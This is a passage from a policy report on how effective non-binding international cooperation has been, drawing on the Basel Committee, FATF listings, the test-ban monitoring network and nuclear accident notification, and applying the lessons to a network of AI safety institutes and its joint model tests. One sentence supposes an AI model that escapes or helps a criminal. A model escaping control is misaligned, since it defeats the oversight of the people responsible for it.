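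The timing supported this suspicion. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. From then on, they behaved much like countries that had already signed. This is partly because the IMF usually urged members to sign only after they had reduced or removed their restrictions.

To correct for selection, von Stein gave each country a hidden tendency to sign, *z*, and a hidden tendency to impose restrictions, *y*:

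*z* = θ + *w*γ + μ

*y* = α + *x*β + ε

Here *w* and *x* are measurable factors, such as economic growth; γ and β are their weights; and θ and α are starting levels. The terms μ and ε cover everything unmeasured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. A committed government is more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions, so μ and ε move in opposite directions. In an ordinary regression, the treaty's estimated effect then includes the effect of that commitment.

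Among signatories, von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 between these unmeasured factors, which is strong evidence of selection. After correcting for this selection, the effect of signing was at most about 13 points, and it was close to zero for countries that had gone two years without restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. A government may remove restrictions early because it is about to stake its reputation on the promise, in which case the treaty caused part of the early improvement. They also pointed out that one variable in von Stein's model marked the years after signing and so predicted perfectly that a country had signed. This makes the estimates from this type of model unreliable, however much data it has.

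Simmons and Hopkins then removed only the correction for selection from von Stein's model. For countries one year past their last restriction, the estimated effect rose just from 13 to 16 points. Most of the gap between 13 and 27 therefore came from other modelling choices, mainly how each model handled the time since a country last had restrictions.

They preferred a method called matching. For each of 66 countries that signed, they looked for countries that had not signed but had similar past restrictions, growth, openness to capital and other traits. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66. The estimates below measure slightly different things, but they show how much the results depend on the comparison.

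| Comparison | Fall in the chance of restrictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All signatories against all non-signatories, using von Stein's counts | 50 |
| Simmons (2000), adjusting for measured differences | up to 27 |
| von Stein, also adjusting for unmeasured differences | up to 13 |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matched countries, year after signing | 24 (95% interval: 4 to 43) |

Matching cannot account for unmeasured traits, and the interval is wide. But even one of the lowest estimates implies that a country one year past its last restrictions has an 11% chance of bringing them back if it has signed the treaty, compared with 24% if it has not. The treaty probably constrained its members, but at least half of the raw difference between members and non-members had other causes.

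The Network's effect will also be hard to isolate by comparing members with non-members in a few years. Several members had set up institutes before the Network existed, so they would probably look more careful than most countries even if it had never met.

### Bank rules and the money-laundering lists

Non-binding rules can spread widely. In 1988, bank supervisors from a group of rich countries agreed on the Basel Accord, a non-binding standard for the capital that banks must hold against losses. *Compliance and International Soft Law* (Ho 2002) examines which of 107 countries implemented it. Market forces explained part of the pattern, which fits the idea that countries adopt such standards to protect their reputations. Democracies were consistently more likely to implement the accord, and there was some evidence that corruption and divided government were associated with less adoption.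 Countries that had been through a banking crisis were also less likely to adopt it.

Ho's data are stronger evidence of which countries adopted the Basel standard than of why they did, because democracies differ from other countries in many ways. Adoption on paper can also hide evasion. National regulators have often helped their banks meet the letter of the Basel rules while avoiding their purpose.

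The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has put more pressure on outsiders than the Basel supervisors have. About once a decade, its assessors review each country against 40 recommendations on money laundering and terrorist financing, and the members then decide whether to put the country on one of two public lists. Countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses go on the grey list, and those that are not cooperating go on the black list. The members originally rejected blacklists and began using them only in 2000.

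The FATF cannot impose economic sanctions itself, as the Philippine research group IBON notes in *PH exits FATF grey list*. Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks and investors do the enforcing instead. A listing warns them that a country is risky, so they lend less there, and the government changes its laws to win them back. In Morse's data from 2010 to 2015, a listing was associated with a drop of about 14% in cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of money flowing through banks.

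Case-Ruchala and Nance questioned this account in a 2021 working paper, *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*. In the version they published in 2024, they noted that the median fall in bank liabilities during the 2007–2009 financial crisis was only about 10%. They also found that gaps in the data had left Morse with 656 of 3,288 quarterly observations and 10 of 47 countries. When they ran a simpler version of the analysis on 2,680 observations, the effect shrank to 2–3% and was no longer statistically significant.

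Case-Ruchala and Nance then extended the data to cover 2000 to 2020 and used a newer method for events that affect countries at different times. They found no significant effect on bank liabilities, investment or World Bank aid. Their interval for quarterly bank liabilities runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%. Morse's estimate lies well inside it, so the study neither confirms nor rules out a large effect.

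Interviews with compliance specialists gave Case-Ruchala and Nance reason to doubt that the lists work by informing banks. Banks already screen customers against dozens of often conflicting lists and buy detailed profiles of individual customers, so they learn little from a list of countries. Yet officials clearly fear the lists, and countries have hired consultants and changed laws to stay off them. Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that the lists work largely because governments believe they do.

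Other studies do find a financial penalty. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) used machine learning to estimate what would have happened without a listing and found a large fall in inflows, which IBON reports as 7.6% of GDP on average. The newest estimate, in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), is smaller, with bank and capital inflows falling by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP around a grey-listing. The paper also compared flows just before and just after the publication date, which helps to separate the effect of the listing from a country's long-standing problems, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Other events close to that date could still distort this result. Only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows returned once a country left the list.

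Given the newest study, a modest financial penalty from grey-listing seems more likely than none. But Lagarda and Verastegui measure money moving through formal channels and do not claim that listings reduce money laundering. Just Security reports criticism from the research group Civic Advisory Hub, which argues that African countries overreact to grey-listing more often than they make real reforms. Case-Ruchala and Nance similarly describe much of the compliance as ceremonial. A rating system can therefore put pressure on governments while doing little about the problem it targets.

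### Pollution, health and conservation

*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compares efforts to protect the North Sea, reduce cross-border air pollution and limit fishing subsidies. Governments agreed on ambitious goals more easily in non-binding forums, mainly because these were more flexible. Binding rules were usually implemented better, though non-binding bodies could also set up intrusive reviews. With only three cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the type of agreement from the effect of the problem it addressed.

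*The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares changes in emissions in countries under a rule with changes over the same years in countries outside it. An EU directive cut emissions by more than the UN's Sofia Protocol on air pollution, and the protocol's apparent success came from EU law that applied to many of the same countries. The study labels the protocol "soft", but it is legally binding and weakly enforced, so enforcement explains the difference better than legal status does.

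Two World Health Organization (WHO) agreements fit this pattern. The WHO's tobacco convention is binding but has little enforcement. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compared global cigarette consumption before and after governments adopted the convention in 2003, and found no significant change in the rate of decline. This comparison cannot show what would have happened without the convention. The WHO's code on recruiting foreign health workers is voluntary. For *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, researchers interviewed informed people in four rich countries four years after the code was adopted. Most knew of no significant policy change that had resulted from it, the same result as eleven months after adoption.

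Voluntary rules may work best when they match what a government already wants. *Internationalization of Protected Areas in Norway and Sweden* reports that the two countries responded similarly to binding conservation rules, but that non-binding norms strengthened traditional nature protection in Sweden and local communities' use of the land in Norway. Soltvedt's *Soft Law, Solid Implementation?* disputes the view that members of the Arctic Council, a forum of Arctic states, ignore its recommendations because they lack legal force. Soltvedt studied how Norway handled six of these recommendations, looking at how precise they were, whether anyone monitored them, and whether affected groups took part. Norway is wealthy and has a capable bureaucracy, so it is a fairly easy test of whether states carry out voluntary recommendations.

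### Broken promises and public opinion

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of a story. The political scientist Michael Tomz used this method in *Reputation and the Effect of International Law on Preferences and Beliefs* (2008). Participants who were told that a proposed policy would violate international law were much more likely to oppose it than those who were not. This suggests that leaders face opposition at home for breaking a treaty.

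Experiments do not always find that legal status changes public opinion. In a 2016 experiment, Chilton and Versteeg told Americans that torture violates international law and found no statistically significant drop in support for torture. Legal status may change opinions mainly on subjects where people do not already hold strong views, and AI model testing is probably one of them.

These experiments mostly compare a legal violation with no violation, so they provide less evidence on whether people object more to breaking a treaty than to breaking a voluntary promise. Tingley and Tomz (2022) came closer to testing this by studying the Paris Agreement, which does not legally require countries to meet their emissions targets. Criticism from other countries increased Americans' support for keeping to the agreement. Breaking a voluntary promise can therefore hurt a government politically if somebody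 complains publicly. In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that participants knew about the rule. The Network's promises are vague and little known, so critics have much less basis for criticism.

### What carries over to AI testing

The evidence gives the Network reason to care more about consequences for non-compliance than about whether its agreements are legally binding. Bank supervisors and the FATF spread standards worldwide without a treaty, while many treaties without enforcement changed very little.

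These effect sizes do not apply to AI agreements, because most of the studies estimate an average across dozens of countries, while companies in only a few countries develop the most advanced AI models. An average effect of 13 or 24 points is weak evidence of whether the United States or China would keep a particular promise. The advantage of small groups may not apply to the Network either, because Poirier had in mind treaties with about five parties or fewer, and the Network has ten members.

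Another difference is how fast AI changes. The Article VIII data cover three decades, and the FATF reviews a country about once every ten years. Reviews that infrequent would miss several generations of AI models. To assess its members, the Network would have to review them at least every year and probably whenever a major developer released a new model.

The FATF's influence also depends on how much a country relies on others. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, which rely on banks in richer countries. In AI, most other members want access to American models, so a poor rating from the Network would put the least pressure on the United States, whose behaviour matters most.

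The Network could still put pressure on companies through their customers, investors and insurers. At present it does not rate developers, and there is no sign that buyers penalise companies for ignoring its guidance. Member governments could create such a penalty without a treaty by refusing to buy models from developers that do not follow it. This would work only if the lost contracts were worth more to a company than the freedom to ignore the guidance.

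## Four earlier cases: bank rules, weapons interdiction, nuclear test monitoring and nuclear accidents

Averages over many agreements show little about how any one of them works, so this section looks at four cases. Bank supervisors have applied common rules since 1988 without a treaty, and governments have cooperated just as informally since 2003 to stop weapons shipments. Government seismologists from both sides of the Cold War spent twenty years designing a monitoring system for nuclear tests, which diplomats then wrote into a treaty. After the Chernobyl accident, governments went straight to a binding convention and finished it in five months.

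### Bank capital rules

In June 1974 West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, while markets in New York were still open. Foreign banks had already paid it in marks and did not receive the dollars it owed them. By the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had set up a committee of supervisors in Basel, Switzerland. According to the Basel Committee's own history, an early aim was to make sure that no bank escaped supervision. The committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility for a bank's foreign branches between the bank's home country and the country where the branch operated.

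Capital became the main concern in the early 1980s, when several Latin American governments could not pay their debts. A bank's capital is mostly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The largest banks' capital had been falling relative to their risks. But a country that made its own banks hold more would put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, so although supervisors all wanted stronger banks, each was reluctant to act first. In 1987 Britain and the United States agreed on a capital rule between themselves. This put pressure on other countries, whose banks wanted to do business in London and New York.

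The whole Committee reached agreement a year later. In the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the supervisors wrote that they "intend to implement" the framework in their own countries. By the end of 1992, a bank's capital had to equal at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, with each asset weighted at 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. A loan of $100 million to an ordinary company was weighted at 100% and needed $8 million of capital. The same sum in home mortgages was weighted at 50% and needed $4 million, and in a rich country's government bonds it needed none. At least half the capital had to be shareholders' equity and published reserves. Each country could decide which other kinds of capital to count towards the rest. According to a footnote, one member thought this too loose and would keep pressing for a stricter definition.

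The supervisors then wrote the framework into their own countries' rules. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's international banks met the minimum. Almost every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the framework, although Ho's study found that democracies did so more readily than others.

The Committee has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including China. Under the Basel Committee's charter (2018), its decisions "do not have legal force", but members commit to adopting the standards on an agreed timetable and undergoing reviews. They should also send representatives senior enough to speak for their institutions, and the charter provides for a permanent secretariat. The Network has none of these arrangements. Bank supervisors can order a bank to raise more capital or take away its licence, while most AI safety institutes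 have no comparable power over developers.

The rules themselves failed in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Since 1996 the Committee had let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for trading risks, and in 2004 the Basel II revision extended this approach to loans. In a 2012 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England looked at about 100 banks that had assets of more than $100 billion at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, their risk-weighted capital ratios, the Basel measure, were not significantly different from those of the survivors.

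Haldane and Madouros also divided each bank's capital by its total assets without any weighting. This cruder ratio distinguished failed banks from survivors better, and was 1.2 percentage points lower on average in the banks that failed. But the risk-weighted measure was the better predictor among some 8,500 American banks, most of them small. Risk weights did worst at the large, complicated banks whose failure did the most damage. Some banks also appear to have used their own models to make their assets look safer as the crisis approached.

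The supervisors admitted much of this in the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2010), which attributes the severity of the crisis to excessive borrowing, capital that had declined in amount and quality, and a shortage of assets that banks could quickly turn into cash. It also notes that countries had defined capital inconsistently. Taxpayers covered large losses. The supervisors had gotten banks in dozens of countries to report the same ratio, but that ratio did not measure the danger. AI safety institutes could likewise agree on a test that fails to measure the danger, and their agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

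Basel III added a minimum for the unweighted ratio, and G20 leaders endorsed the main new standards in November 2010. The Committee did not begin peer review until 2012. In these reviews, assessors compare each member's rules with the Basel text and publish a grade.

The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) graded the EU's rules materially non-compliant overall, the third of four grades. Of the 14 components it covered, it found eight compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. The lowest grade went to an exemption that reduced the capital banks needed for certain derivatives, which are contracts tied to the value of something else. The committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*, published the same day, gave two components the third grade and none the fourth. *The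 European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, pointed out that no other jurisdiction reviewed by then had received such a low overall grade.

The Committee reports that many jurisdictions changed their rules because of these reviews. But the EU kept its derivatives exemption, which remains in its current law, so a large jurisdiction could accept a bad grade rather than change the rule. The assessors also looked only at written rules, not at how strictly supervisors applied them or whether any particular bank held enough capital.

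Without a legal deadline, the timetable has slipped badly. The Basel Committee finished the last parts of Basel III between 2017 and 2019 and set them to take effect in January 2023. By 30 September 2026, according to its latest count, three quarters of the members had published all the rules and only 47% had put them fully into effect. The new rules on credit risk applied in around 85% of jurisdictions, while progress was slowest on trading risk. Russia has not updated its status since 2021. American regulators were still proposing changes on 19 March 2026. *Basel III* (2026), a comparison by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, describes their package as a significant recalibration with adjustments specific to the United States. The Committee does not expect to publish its review of how the United States has applied the new risk weights until 2029, twelve years after announcing the weights.

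### Stopping weapons shipments

On 9 December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea. The boarding party found 15 North Korean short-range missiles under sacks of cement (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*). The Spanish handed the ship to the United States, which could find no legal ground for keeping the missiles and soon let the ship sail on to Yemen, which had bought them.

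President George W. Bush responded on 31 May 2003 by announcing the Proliferation Security Initiative, a scheme for intercepting nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles and their parts. Eleven countries joined at the start. John Bolton, the American official in charge of it, called it a "political arrangement" and an "activity" in an interview with Arms Control Today. It has no treaty or secretariat. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) explains that it creates no new legal framework and relies on existing national powers and international law.

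In September 2003, the participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative set out what they would do in the *Statement of Interdiction Principles*, which presents the scheme as an addition to existing non-proliferation treaties. *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, an article by a law professor at the US Naval War College, notes that they had seemed ready for forceful action at an earlier meeting in Brisbane but took a far more cautious approach in Paris two months later.

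The method follows from the law of the sea. A country can search a ship in its own ports and, within limits, in its coastal waters. On the high seas, normally only the country whose flag the ship flies can permit a boarding. So when one government learns that a ship may be carrying parts for uranium centrifuges, for example, it asks a partner with the legal power to act. According to the US State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2003), participants undertake to stop suspect ships in their own waters, make suspect aircraft land for inspection, and keep their ports from serving as transfer points. They also agree to let others board their ships "under the appropriate circumstances", which leaves each government as free to refuse as the Network's members are.

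It is hard to tell how much the scheme has achieved. Participation grew from 11 countries to 105 by June 2018, but endorsing the principles requires very little. Governments usually keep interceptions secret, so the evidence consists of a few public claims, the best known of which is contested.

In October 2003 Italian and German authorities diverted the ship *BBC China* to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme. American officials repeatedly credited the Proliferation Security Initiative with the seizure. Arms Control Wonk's *PSI Lacks Sweet Libya Skills* (2005) quotes Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, making the claim as late as May 2005. Boese (2005), in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, found that the seizure did not happen because of the initiative. John Wolf, a former Assistant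 Secretary of State for Nonproliferation, and officials from participating governments agreed that it was not one of the initiative's operations.

Arms Control Today (2006) reported that Robert Joseph, another senior State Department official, repeated the claim after the correction. In July 2006 he told an audience that the initiative had played a key role in helping to stop more than 30 shipments, and he singled out the *BBC China* as his example. The magazine attributed the disagreement partly to the initiative's ambiguity. If it has no staff, register of members or case files, nobody can tell where it ends and ordinary cooperation between allies begins. The countries involved in the seizure were all members and might well have helped one another anyway.

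The sceptics saw some value in the scheme. *Putting PSI into Perspective* (Cirincione and Williams, 2005) called it a good programme and a useful extension of export controls, but one that its supporters had "puffed up out of proportion". The scheme does not oblige any country to stop a ship or allow a boarding, and China has stayed outside it. A ship that flies the flag of an unwilling country and avoids participants' ports is beyond the scheme's reach.

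From 2004, the United States closed part of this gap by signing binding agreements on boarding with Liberia, Panama and other countries where many merchant ships are registered. Under several of these treaties, a country that does not answer a boarding request within a few hours is treated as having consented. The informal scheme recruited partners and got them used to working together, but the United States wanted treaties where it needed quick answers.

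### Listening for nuclear tests

Monitors can easily detect a nuclear explosion in the air or the ocean, but one deep underground shakes the earth much as an earthquake does. No political agreement could remove this technical problem. The governments negotiating a complete test ban in the late 1950s and early 1960s narrowed many of their differences, but verification remained the main problem, according to a United Nations history. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

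Early claims about detection were also unreliable. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the United States fired its first fully contained underground nuclear test, Rainier, in September 1957. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had not detected it beyond 400 kilometres. After seismologists protested, the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres based on a recording from Alaska, although that recording showed many similar signals the same day.

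Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out what a monitoring system would need. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 stations on land, each with about ten sensors. The experts thought such a system would identify 90% of the earthquakes as strong as an explosion of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10%, which the Soviet Union estimated at 20 a year and the United States at 100. The difference mattered a great deal because the Soviet government did not want foreign inspectors on its territory.

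Nobody built that system, and scientists went on meeting occasionally until 1973. Two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, then concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a result, and they wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a global network of stations, a way to send their data, and centres to analyse it. The group could not negotiate a treaty, and countries had no treaty obligation to contribute to its work.

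The group included experts from rival states. East and West Germany, India and Pakistan, and the Soviet Union and the United States all sent experts to at least one of the first four sessions, although the Soviet Union missed the first. Chinese experts were attending by 1986. By 1991, when the group reported on its work to the Conference on Disarmament, experts from 32 countries, including Indonesia, Iran, Kenya and Zambia, had given it information on national research.

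The group began by sharing small amounts of harmless data. Each station measured when a signal arrived and how strong it was, and sent these figures, which the experts called Level I data, by telex over the lines that national weather services already used. Level II data, the full recording of a signal, contained far more information, and at first a country would send it only on request for events of special interest. Most of the signals came from natural earthquakes, which probably made sharing easier because governments seldom have reason to hide an earthquake.

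Three large trials followed. The first, in 1984, used Level I data. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data as well, and the 1991 trial included both. It used experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The last trial began in January 1995 and ran for five years through a single centre in Arlington. More than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff, and the centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events. Member countries' laboratories supplied much of the money and equipment throughout.

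Diplomats used this work when they began negotiating a complete ban at the Geneva conference in 1994. Their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, included taking the group's work into account. Seismic monitoring was by then the best developed of the four technologies in the planned system, and Ringdal (1996) attributed this largely to the group. The other three detect radioactive particles, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and their networks follow the seismic model. After governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, the centre in Arlington gradually transferred its software to a new centre in Vienna. Many of the experts went to work there or became their countries' delegates.

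Most of this history comes from participants, including Console, a member of the group, and Ringdal, its scientific secretary. They have reason to think well of the group, but there is little doubt about its influence, because the equipment, software and staff moved from the trials to the treaty's organisation.

The group could not make governments want a ban. It worked for more than seventeen years before negotiations began, and they began because the Cold War had ended and the main nuclear powers were testing less. Its technical work could not bring the treaty into force either. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of China, India and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), had already described more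 than a decade of political and institutional obstacles.

The monitoring system runs anyway, with roughly 300 stations. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty* (2026) dates the latest to 2017. This is the best evidence that governments can operate a verification system without a treaty in force. But the system still relies on a negotiated treaty that specifies where the stations go, and the signatories pay for a permanent organisation in Vienna to prepare for the treaty's entry into force.

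Parts of the system do depend on legal force. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can demand an inspection at the site of a suspicious event, and countries send their data voluntarily. In August 2019 an explosion during a weapons test near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people and released radiation. Within days, several Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting. A Russian deputy foreign minister responded that sharing the data was voluntary. Some stations resumed later, but for a short time Russia, the government with the most to hide, could switch off the instruments nearest to the accident.

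### Warning of nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms. The Swedes worked out that the source was abroad and asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet media confirmed the accident that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion. By then winds had carried radioactive material over much of northern Europe, where officials had to decide whether milk was safe to drink without knowing what had happened.

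In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body in Vienna, published non-binding guidelines on which nuclear accidents a country should report and what information it should give. Experts from member states had helped to write them, but very few governments acted on them. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, government experts met in Vienna for about four weeks that summer and used the guidelines as a starting point for a treaty. The IAEA's member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September. It entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. More than 120 states are now parties.

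The main duty applies when an accident at a civil or military reactor, or at several other kinds of facility, releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The responsible state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, of the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then keep supplying information that helps others protect people, such as the probable cause, the weather, and the amount and type of material released. Each party also names an authority that can send and receive warnings, and the IAEA keeps a contact point open at all hours.

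The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the convention encourages states to report them, and the five nuclear powers of the time declared that they would. The convention provides for no inspections or penalties. A party can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but many states opted out of that procedure when they joined, and no state has gone to court over a missing notification.

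States have generally used the system when an accident was public anyway. In June 2008 the Krško plant in Slovenia had a coolant leak. No radiation escaped, so Slovenia probably had no legal duty to warn anyone, but it alerted its neighbours the same day. It sent Austria the first notice on a form meant for exercises, and the Austrians complained. This kind of mistake is easy to fix through practice, and the IAEA runs regular drills, some with dozens of countries.

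Japan reported the accident at Fukushima to the IAEA on 11 March 2011, the day the tsunami struck. But the convention required less than other governments needed. Within days the agency's Japanese director general, Yukiya Amano, asked Tokyo for faster and more detailed information. In April the plant's operator released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea protested that it had received no warning. Japan argued that the convention did not cover the release because it was too small to matter for another country's safety.

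The weakness is clearer where a government wants to keep an accident quiet. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope not found in nature. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a source, and none admitted to one. A large team of scientists later concluded from the pattern of measurements that it had probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, but Russia denied this. The amounts over Europe were harmless, so even if Mayak was the source, Russia could have argued that the convention did not require a warning. Russia also treated the Nyonoksa explosion as a military matter and told other governments little.

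The state that has had the accident decides for itself whether it is serious enough to report. Independent measurement is the only check on that decision, as it was at Forsmark in 1986. This weakness would be worse in an incident channel for AI, for example between China and the United States, because a model that escapes or helps a criminal leaves no radioactive cloud for other countries to detect.

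The convention still improved on what came before it. A government that stays silent about a serious accident now breaks a specific promise, and officials who want to issue a warning know whom to call and what to tell them. Chayes and Chayes's point about official routine applies better to the convention than to the Network, because the convention's rule is fairly precise.

### The four cases compared

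| Case | Task | Legal form | Why members act | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, from 1974 | Common standards, later peer review | Non-binding accords and charter, permanent secretariat | Supervisors have legal powers at home, and banks need access to foreign markets | 8% capital minimum in almost every country with international banks | The rules missed the risks behind the 2007–2009 crisis, and members apply new ones years late |
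| Proliferation Security Initiative, from 2003 | Joint action against shipments | Statement of principles, no treaty or secretariat | Shared intelligence and alliances | More than 100 participants, but a disputed record of seizures | No power over ships from unwilling countries |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | Designing and testing verification | Expert group with a mandate from a disarmament conference | Scientific interest and support from national laboratories | The seismic part of the test-ban monitoring system | No influence over when governments would negotiate or ratify |
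| Early Notification Convention, from 1986 | Warning in a crisis | Binding treaty, run through an existing agency | Legal duty and permanent contact points | Prompt notices of publicly known accidents | The responsible state judges what it must report, and silence brings no penalty |

Membership and members' powers at home explain more of the differences between these cases than legal form, which does not separate the successes from the failures. The treaty has the weakest check on cheating of any arrangement that tried to have one, while bank supervisors built a more demanding review without legal force. The Basel Committee could change banks' behaviour because its members already controlled the banks. The seismologists had no authority over anyone, but they didn't need it for research, and the governments that a test ban would have to bind took part.

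### Do networks prepare treaties?

The Group of Scientific Experts fits Raustiala's argument that networks make formal agreements easier to reach. Participants at a 2019 conference drew the lesson that technical work is worth continuing even when political progress has stalled (Wilton Park 2019). Brazil and Norway have tried to repeat the approach. VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, describes their proposal in *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). The proposed UN group would bring together experts from countries with and without nuclear weapons.

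Chernobyl partly supports the argument too. The 1985 guidelines helped diplomats finish a treaty in one summer, but for more than a year before the accident almost nobody had wanted to make them binding. In both nuclear cases, outside events prompted governments to act, and experts then shortened the work. An AI treaty that followed a disaster would need its technical parts ready in advance, since political interest might last only a few months.

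The Basel Committee is the clearest counterexample. It has produced detailed, converging rules for half a century, but its members have never turned them into a worldwide treaty. They have had little reason to, since ratifying each change would have been laborious. The Committee amended its 1988 accord in 1991, 1995 and 1996 and replaced it in 2004. The rules instead became binding through domestic and European law. While the supervisors were still drafting the 1988 accord, the European Community was preparing its own capital rules and tried to keep the two consistent. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) describes the same change from soft law to hard law in supervisory colleges, the groups in which several countries' regulators jointly oversee one bank.

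The Network can take that route only where a member can write the Network's guidance into law and that law applies to a developer. The EU meets both conditions to some extent. Most other members would need new domestic legislation, which may be easier to get than a treaty but would leave American companies mostly subject to American law.

The founders of the Proliferation Security Initiative distrusted binding arms control, so they chose an informal scheme that was never meant to lead to a treaty. Binding rules followed anyway, including a 2004 Security Council resolution that requires every state to outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists and a 2005 protocol on boarding ships. But governments had started discussing the protocol before the initiative existed, so the initiative deserves at most part of the credit. Where a powerful member prefers to avoid binding commitments,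 an informal arrangement can last for decades without becoming binding. The American institute has been instructed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, which suggests that the Network has such a member.

Four cases are too few to show how often networks lead to treaties. They are also biased toward success, because historians write about groups like the seismologists and rarely about expert groups that met for years without results. Still, the group that did prepare a treaty was working at the request of a body that negotiates treaties, and it included experts from the rival governments whose agreement the treaty would need. The Network has neither advantage, since its founding statement mentions no treaty and its members do not include China. It could therefore develop excellent methods for checking AI models and have no negotiators to give them to.

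## The Network's joint tests of AI models

The Network's members have run three joint tests, in which several institutes evaluate the same AI models and compare what they find. According to theories of cooperation, this should be among their easier tasks, because agreeing on a test format is mostly a coordination problem. The institutes cared more about learning how to test models together than about the scores, but the exercises are still useful evidence on whether one government could rely on another's tests.

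| | Pilot | Multilingual test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October–November 2024 | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Institutes | Britain, Singapore, United States | Australia, Britain, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | The same nine as in the multilingual test |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each of two strands |
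| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language, on five kinds of harm | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language, plus 119 hacking puzzles |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, in the fraud and data-leak strand |

The American institute helped lead the pilot, but neither later report lists it as a participant. It was still somewhat involved, since the agent test used its version of one hacking benchmark and it hosted the members' San Diego meeting in December 2025. Joint tests like these need few resources, so its absence is weak evidence against the idea that members will keep taking part voluntarily.

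### One model in three laboratories

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They knew that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but chose them because they wanted to learn about the process.

One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of primary-school maths word problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. Britain got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, but Singapore got 89.9%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words)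 the model could produce while reasoning, and to how each institute's software picked the final answer out of the text.

After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Britain's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, slightly more than the stated margins of error would explain. Someone who saw only the original figures might have thought Singapore had tested a weaker model.

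The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found.

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
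| Britain | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |

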